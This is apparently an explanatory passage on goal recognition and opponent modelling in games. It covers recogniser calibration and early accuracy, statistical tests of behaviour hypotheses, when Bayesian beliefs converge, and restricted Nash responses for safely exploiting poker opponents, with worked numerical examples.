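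Calibration isn't enough by itself, either. Suppose eight out of ten actors go to A, and a recogniser always gives A a probability of 0.8, regardless of the trajectory. It is perfectly calibrated, but its output doesn't help the observer distinguish the actors going to A from the others.

### Accuracy when the decision is due

A recogniser may identify every goal correctly by the end of a trajectory and still be of little use, because the observer usually has to respond much earlier. The grid from the first section puts a limit on how well any recogniser can do early on. Suppose A, B and C are equally likely and actors pick one of the shortest routes at random. An ideal observer that knows this would achieve the following:

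| Moves seen | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often its top goal is right | 67% | 85% | 94% | 98% |
| Probability of A if every move was right | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.97 |

An observer with a threshold of 0.8 can commit to A after two moves to the right. If it has to set off after the first move, it should take the middle position, even though it would eventually identify every goal.

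The observer may also be able to wait. After a first move to the right, there is an 82% chance that the second move is also to the right, which would raise A's probability to 0.81. Otherwise the actor moves up and the goal must be C. An observer that waits for the second move and then commits will earn 0.82 × 0.81 + 0.18 × 1 = 0.85 on average, compared with 0.80 for hedging immediately. Waiting is worthwhile if the delay reduces this average by less than 0.05.

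Real recognisers can be badly overconfident early in a plan. In the kitchen tests by Zhang and colleagues, the top answer was right only 10.5% of the time when a fifth of the plan had been observed. The shortlist had at most five meals, so the top answer always had a probability of at least 0.2, about twice its accuracy. An average over all stages would hide this early overconfidence.

Repeated checking can also make an observer overconfident. Suppose goals A and B are equally likely, and a recogniser that uses only the latest observation identifies the right goal 80% of the time. The observer checks it up to five times and acts the first time it identifies A. If the goal is A, the observer will almost certainly act. If the goal is B, there is a 67% chance that at least one of five checks would wrongly identify A. When the observer acts, A is therefore the true goal only 60% of the time.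 A recogniser that combined all the observations correctly would avoid this problem. With any other recogniser, the designer has to measure calibration using the observer's stopping rule.

### Testing the model during play

Calibration describes how well the recogniser did with past actors. An observer also needs to know whether its model fits the actor it is facing now, and the posterior can't show this. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015) points out that a posterior measures how likely the candidates are relative to one another. Even if all the probability ends up on one candidate, that candidate may be wrong.

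*Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?* (Albrecht and Ramamoorthy, 2019) describes a way to test whether the observed actions could plausibly have come from the behaviour the observer expects, without an alternative hypothesis. The paper illustrates the problem using an agent that chooses among three actions. The last column below applies one of the paper's scores, the predicted probability of the chosen action divided by that of the most likely action.

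| Step | Predicted probabilities of actions 1, 2 and 3 | Action taken | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3, 0.1, 0.6 | 2 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 1 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.7, 0.1, 0.2 | 3 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 0.0, 0.4, 0.6 | 3 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | 2 | 0.50 |

Every action was possible under the hypothesis, so no single action refutes it. But the five actions' average score is 0.47, whereas an agent that followed the hypothesis would average 0.81. Such an agent would average 0.47 or lower only about 0.3% of the time, which is good reason to doubt the hypothesis after just five actions.

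In longer interactions there are too many possible sequences to calculate this chance exactly, so the test estimates it by simulation:

1. At each step, the observer records the action taken and also draws an imaginary action from its hypothesis.
2. It scores the real sequence and the imaginary one, and averages the difference between their scores over time.
3. It draws further imaginary sequences, 50 in most of the experiments, and compares each with the first imaginary one. This shows how large the difference tends to be when the hypothesis is true.
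4. It fits a curve to those differences. The curve can be lopsided, as the differences often are early on.
5. It rejects the hypothesis if the curve's height at the real difference is less than 1% of its peak.

For a symmetrical bell curve, the last step means rejecting a hypothesis at about three standard deviations. A correct hypothesis would exceed that threshold at only 0.24% of steps, but it would still be rejected occasionally over thousands of steps. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy therefore suggest that an agent respond to persistent rejection by forming a new hypothesis or falling back on the strategy with the best worst-case outcome.

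The first test of the method used agents that chose actions at random, with different probabilities at each step. There were 1,000 interactions of 10,000 steps each, and the observer had a correct hypothesis in half of them. With most combinations of scores, the observer correctly decided whether to reject its hypothesis at close to 100% of steps, even with 20 possible actions. The main exception was a score that only compared how often each action occurred overall. Over time, all these agents used every action about equally often, so the score couldn't distinguish them.

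The test did less well in 78 simple games with agents that adapted to the other player. It generally accepted correct hypotheses but rejected wrong ones with mixed success, because it only uses the agent's responses to situations that arise. If an agent would retaliate against an attack but nobody attacks it, a hypothesis that omits the retaliation passes. Accuracy improved significantly when the other player acted at random, which exposed more of the agent's behaviour. Accuracy stayed relatively low for agents controlled by neural networks, partly because some of these networks behaved almost identically.

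An observer can apply this test to an inferred goal, because a goal and a model of how the actor chooses together give a probability for each action. It can also test its whole posterior by averaging the predictions for all the goals, weighted by each goal's probability. The observer can't tell from a rejection whether the goal, the value of β or the map is wrong, but an error in any of them is a reason not to commit.

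Passing the test is weaker evidence. In an earlier section, an actor walks right three times and up six times to (3,6), a goal that isn't on the observer's list. If the observer expects a random shortest route to C, the actor's average score is 0.83, compared with an expected 0.90. That difference is well within chance, so the test would find nothing wrong until the actor stopped. The test could never reject the reversed explanations that Armstrong and Mindermann describe, because they predict exactly the same moves.

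### What beliefs converge to

If the observer can keep watching, its posterior may eventually lead to accurate predictions even if its prior was poor. Albrecht and colleagues studied when this happens for beliefs over types. A type is a complete description of how an agent behaves, such as "heads for C with β = 2". They extended a 1993 theorem by Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer, which says that the observer's predictions become as accurate as it likes if:

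- the agent keeps the same type throughout;
- its true type is on the observer's list;
- the observer starts by giving every type on the list some probability;
- the observer updates its beliefs with Bayes' rule.

The theorem doesn't limit how long the predictions take to become accurate, so they may do so only after the decision is due. It also guarantees only correct predictions, not knowledge of the type. In one of the paper's examples, a partner cooperates as long as the observer does. If the observer defects, the partner may start retaliating and never stop, with probability 0.1 for one type and 0.5 for the other. An observer that never defects predicts its partner perfectly but never learns its type, which it would need to know before deciding to defect. If an observer with equal priors defects once and the partner retaliates, the probability that the partner is the harsher type rises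 to 0.83 and stays there, because the two types behave identically from then on.

Bayes' rule can break down when the agent changes type. Suppose one type always plays A, another always plays B, and the agent picks a type at random each round. Once the agent has played both actions, its history has probability zero under either type, and the posterior is undefined. Adding the probabilities each type assigns to the observed actions, instead of multiplying them, gives a posterior that correctly settles at 1/2 for each type. But this method can be wrong when the agent's type is fixed and the possible types share actions. If the agent always plays A and the alternative type plays A half the time, the posterior settles at 2/3 and 1/3, although the first type is the true one. The method is sure to work only if the types eventually stop choosing the same actions and stop acting at random.

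The agent's true type may also be missing from the list, and the result then depends on whether the error affects the observer's choices. Suppose an agent alternates between left and right, starting with left, and the observer succeeds as soon as it makes the same choice as the agent. One list contains a type that always goes right and a type that repeats left, right, right. Both types are wrong about half the time, but both correctly predict that the agent will go right in the second round, so the observer succeeds by then. Another list contains only a type that alternates starting with right. An observer that plans with this type makes the opposite choice from the agent in every round and never succeeds, though it expects to succeed each time.

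Albrecht and colleagues suggest adding to the list a model that learns from the agent's behaviour, so that the observer isn't limited to its original guesses. They also prove that wrong types do no harm if the observer's task unfolds with the same probabilities as it would with the true types. A designer can check this condition by computer, but only in advance and only for agents whose true types are known.

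An observer may identify the other player's type quickly and still be too late to undo the effects of a bad start. In one set of experiments, each observer had a list of ten types that included the true one. It often identified the true type within three to five rounds, and usually within 20. Its prior could still affect its payoffs much later, because its first moves had changed how the other player behaved.

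### Limiting the loss from a wrong model

An observer can also choose a response that does reasonably well if its model of the opponent is right and not too badly if the model is wrong. In zero-sum games, researchers measure the risk by exploitability, which is how far the observer's average payoff could fall below the value of the game against the most damaging opponent strategy. An equilibrium strategy has an exploitability of 0. The best response to a model may be highly exploitable, since it does nothing to protect the observer from an opponent that behaves differently.

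Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, introduced a compromise called the restricted Nash response. The agent prepares for an opponent that follows the model with probability p and is otherwise free to play whatever hurts the agent most:

```
maxx  [ p · u(x, model)  +  (1 − p) · miny u(x, y) ]
```

If p is 0, the result is an equilibrium strategy, and if p is 1 it is the best response to the model. Suppose the model says that an opponent in rock-paper-scissors always plays rock:

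| p | Restricted Nash response | Average if the model is right | Worst-case average |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 1/3 | each option 1/3 of the time | 0 | 0 |
| between 1/3 and 2/3 | paper 2/3, rock 1/3 | +0.67 | −0.33 |
| above 2/3 | always paper | +1 | −1 |

The middle strategy gets two thirds of the possible gain for one third of the risk. Tossing a coin to choose between the other two strategies would give a smaller gain for a larger risk, earning 0.5 if the model is right and −0.5 at worst.

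In two-player Texas Hold'em, Johanson and colleagues found that restricted responses were substantially more robust than best responses and could still exploit a suspected tendency. In *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, Li and Huang (2026) measured the tradeoff between gain and exploitability in Leduc hold'em, a very small version of poker. Against an opponent that called too often, a restricted response with p = 0.5 kept 46% of the best response's gain with only 6% of its exploitability. The results varied considerably between opponents, and against those close to equilibrium, a restricted response could gain almost nothing at low risk.

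Johanson and Bowling, in *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies*, adapt the method to limited data by setting p separately for each decision, so the agent can rely on the model more where it has more observations. *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games* (2021) proves that p still controls the trade-off when the agent looks only part of the way through a large game. *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) extends the idea to games with more than two players and games that aren't zero-sum.

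Choosing p doesn't directly set a limit on the loss. Li and Huang's method therefore starts from a limit and adjusts p to fit it:

1. The agent plays an equilibrium strategy and counts how often the opponent takes each action in each kind of situation.
2. It treats a difference from equilibrium as real only once it is too large to be chance, with an allowance for repeated checking.
3. It builds a model from the smallest differences consistent with the data, and computes restricted responses for several values of p.
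4. Before playing a response, it calculates how much the worst possible opponent could win against it. If this is over the limit, the agent doesn't play the response.

The table compares the gains of this method and four others against 24 opponents, in chips per hand. Each game lasted 800 hands, and the gains are averages over the last 160. The limit was 0.15.

| Method | Gain over equilibrium | Highest exploitability |
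|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 0 | 0 |
| Best response, with the opponent's strategy known | 1.169 | 6.11 |
| Best response to the model half the time, otherwise equilibrium | 0.227 | 2.04 |
| Restricted response with p fixed at 0.5 | 0.193 | 0.143 |
| Restricted response with p adjusted to the limit | 0.209 | 0.150 |

The third and fifth methods earned about the same, but the third had nearly 14 times the risk. The fourth method's exploitability stayed below 0.15 only because p = 0.5 happened to be safe against these opponents. On a smaller set, fixing p at 0.7 gave an exploitability of 0.248.

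Li and Huang also tested opponents that set out to punish the agent. One pretended to have a weakness, waited for the agent to exploit it, then switched to the strategy that hurt the agent most. The agent lost 0.009 chips per hand on average, while a version without the limit lost 1.25. The limit held in all 36,000 hands that Li and Huang checked, across three games. It holds even if the model is wrong, because the agent checks its own strategy against every possible opponent. However, it requires a zero-sum game small enough to search completely, and it limits only the average loss, so the agent can still lose more in a particular hand through bad luck.

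A stricter standard allows no expected loss at all over the whole match. Safe opponent exploitation, as Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, define it, means trying to profit from an opponent's mistakes while guaranteeing at least the value of the game on average. Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm studied strategies of this kind in 2015. The agent can keep the guarantee by risking only what the opponent's mistakes have already given it. In a simple repeated game with value v, it keeps an account k that starts at 0. Each round it plays a strategy x with an exploitability of at most k. When it sees the opponent's action a, it updates the account:

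```
new k  =  k + u(x, a) − v
```

A strategy with an exploitability of at most k earns at least v − k on average against any action, so the account can't fall below 0. The agent must credit itself with the average payoff of its strategy against the opponent's action, not with what it actually won, because otherwise it would risk winnings that came from luck.

This guarantee can make the agent give up large gains. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy never adds to the account, so the agent is never allowed to exploit an opponent that always plays rock. Suppose instead that the opponent sometimes forfeits a round by missing its turn. The first forfeit raises the account to 1, and the agent can then safely play paper for a round. If the opponent plays rock, the account rises to 2, and if it plays scissors, the account returns to 0.

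The standard method also needs an equilibrium strategy, which nobody can compute exactly for the largest poker games. Jeary and Turrini replace the value of the game with the worst-case payoff of the agent's own approximate strategy. The guarantee is lower, but an agent can use it in practice.

### What caution costs

An agent that always guards against the worst case may give up most of what it could win. Li and Huang's cautious agent, for example, earned 18% of what was possible with full knowledge of the opponent. In a larger version of the game, they tested it against three opponents that each made a serious mistake in a rare situation. A best response would have earned at least 1.30 chips per hand against each, but the agent earned nothing in 800 hands because it never saw the mistake often enough to confirm it.

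Observing an opponent for longer recovers some of the loss. Li and Huang also tested the agent against 12 opponents that each deviated slightly from equilibrium in many situations. It began to exploit only one of them in matches of 800 hands, but seven in matches of 5,000. An agent can't wait for more evidence if it meets an opponent only briefly or has a single chance to block a goal.

Whether the objection is right depends mainly on what the opponent would do if the model were wrong. Suppose there is a 30% chance that an opponent always plays rock. If it otherwise picks at random, the agent should play paper every time. This earns an average of 0.3 per round, and although the strategy is exploitable in theory, this opponent would not exploit it. If the opponent is otherwise an expert that expects paper, the same strategy loses an average of 0.4 per round, so the agent should play the equilibrium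 strategy instead.

Many opponents are closer to the first case. Nashed and Zilberstein cite a study of rock-paper-scissors in which people played in predictable ways that their human opponents couldn't recognise or exploit. Partners don't try to exploit the agent, so preparing for the worst case makes little sense with them. The commitment threshold is a better guide because it is based on the loss from an honest mistake rather than from an attack.

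Holding back can also work out better for the agent. Nashed and Zilberstein point out that an agent that exploits a weakness immediately may alert its opponent and lose the chance to exploit it when more is at stake. If the opponent can set traps, holding back also keeps the agent from falling into one.
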